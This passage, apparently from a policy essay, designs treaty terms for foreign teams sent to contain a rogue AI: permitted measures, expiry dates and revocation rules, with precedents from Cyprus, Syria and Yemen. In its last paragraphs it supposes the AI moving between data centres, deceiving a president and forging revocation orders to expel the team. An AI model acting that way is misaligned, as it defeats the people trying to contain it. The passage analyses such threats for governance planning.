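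The permitted measures should be a closed list. The team might inspect the data centres, disconnect them from outside networks and run the grid by hand. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests two more, suspending access to a dangerous model and monitoring computing clusters for copies of it. Soldiers could guard named sites but not police crowds. Broad wording is easy to stretch. In 2019 Turkey cited a 1998 agreement with Syria as part of its justification for an offensive in northern Syria. The agreement allowed "all necessary security measures" within five kilometres of the border, but Turkish forces went much further. Because a closed list may leave out a site the system moves to, one deputy should stay with the team to approve additions, much as Benin kept Nigerian troops under its own command.

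The Treaty of Guarantee set no end date, and Turkish troops are still in Cyprus more than fifty years later. In the example state, permission could expire after 14 days unless the cabinet or parliament renews it in person. The system may still be running on day 14, and a government that depends on foreign engineers may renew every time they ask, so local staff need training from the start. The example state's treaty should itself lapse six months after each election unless the new parliament approves it again. That would partly answer Roth's objection, because one parliament's consent would last at most six months into the next parliament's term.

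The rule for disputed revocation matters most if officials disagree or the system has misled them. The president, or parliament by a vote, could revoke permission at any time. The deputies' codes could speed up verification, but a plain statement by the president in person must also count, since a treaty probably cannot make revocation depend on a formality. A partner's diplomat would have six hours to confirm in person any order to leave. Until then the team would only keep power flowing to hospitals, and it would leave after a short handover if the order stood. If the president and parliament disagreed, as Yemen's leaders did over the Emirati troops, the team would still leave unless the country's highest court ruled within two days that the permission remained valid.

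This rule makes the team easy to expel, and a rogue system could exploit that by sending forged revocations every few hours. Each would halt the work while a diplomat drove to see the president. The treaty could let the team ignore further electronic messages once the president has confirmed in person that he wants it to stay. If the president himself later tells the team to leave, the treaty should still require it to go, even if the system has deceived him.
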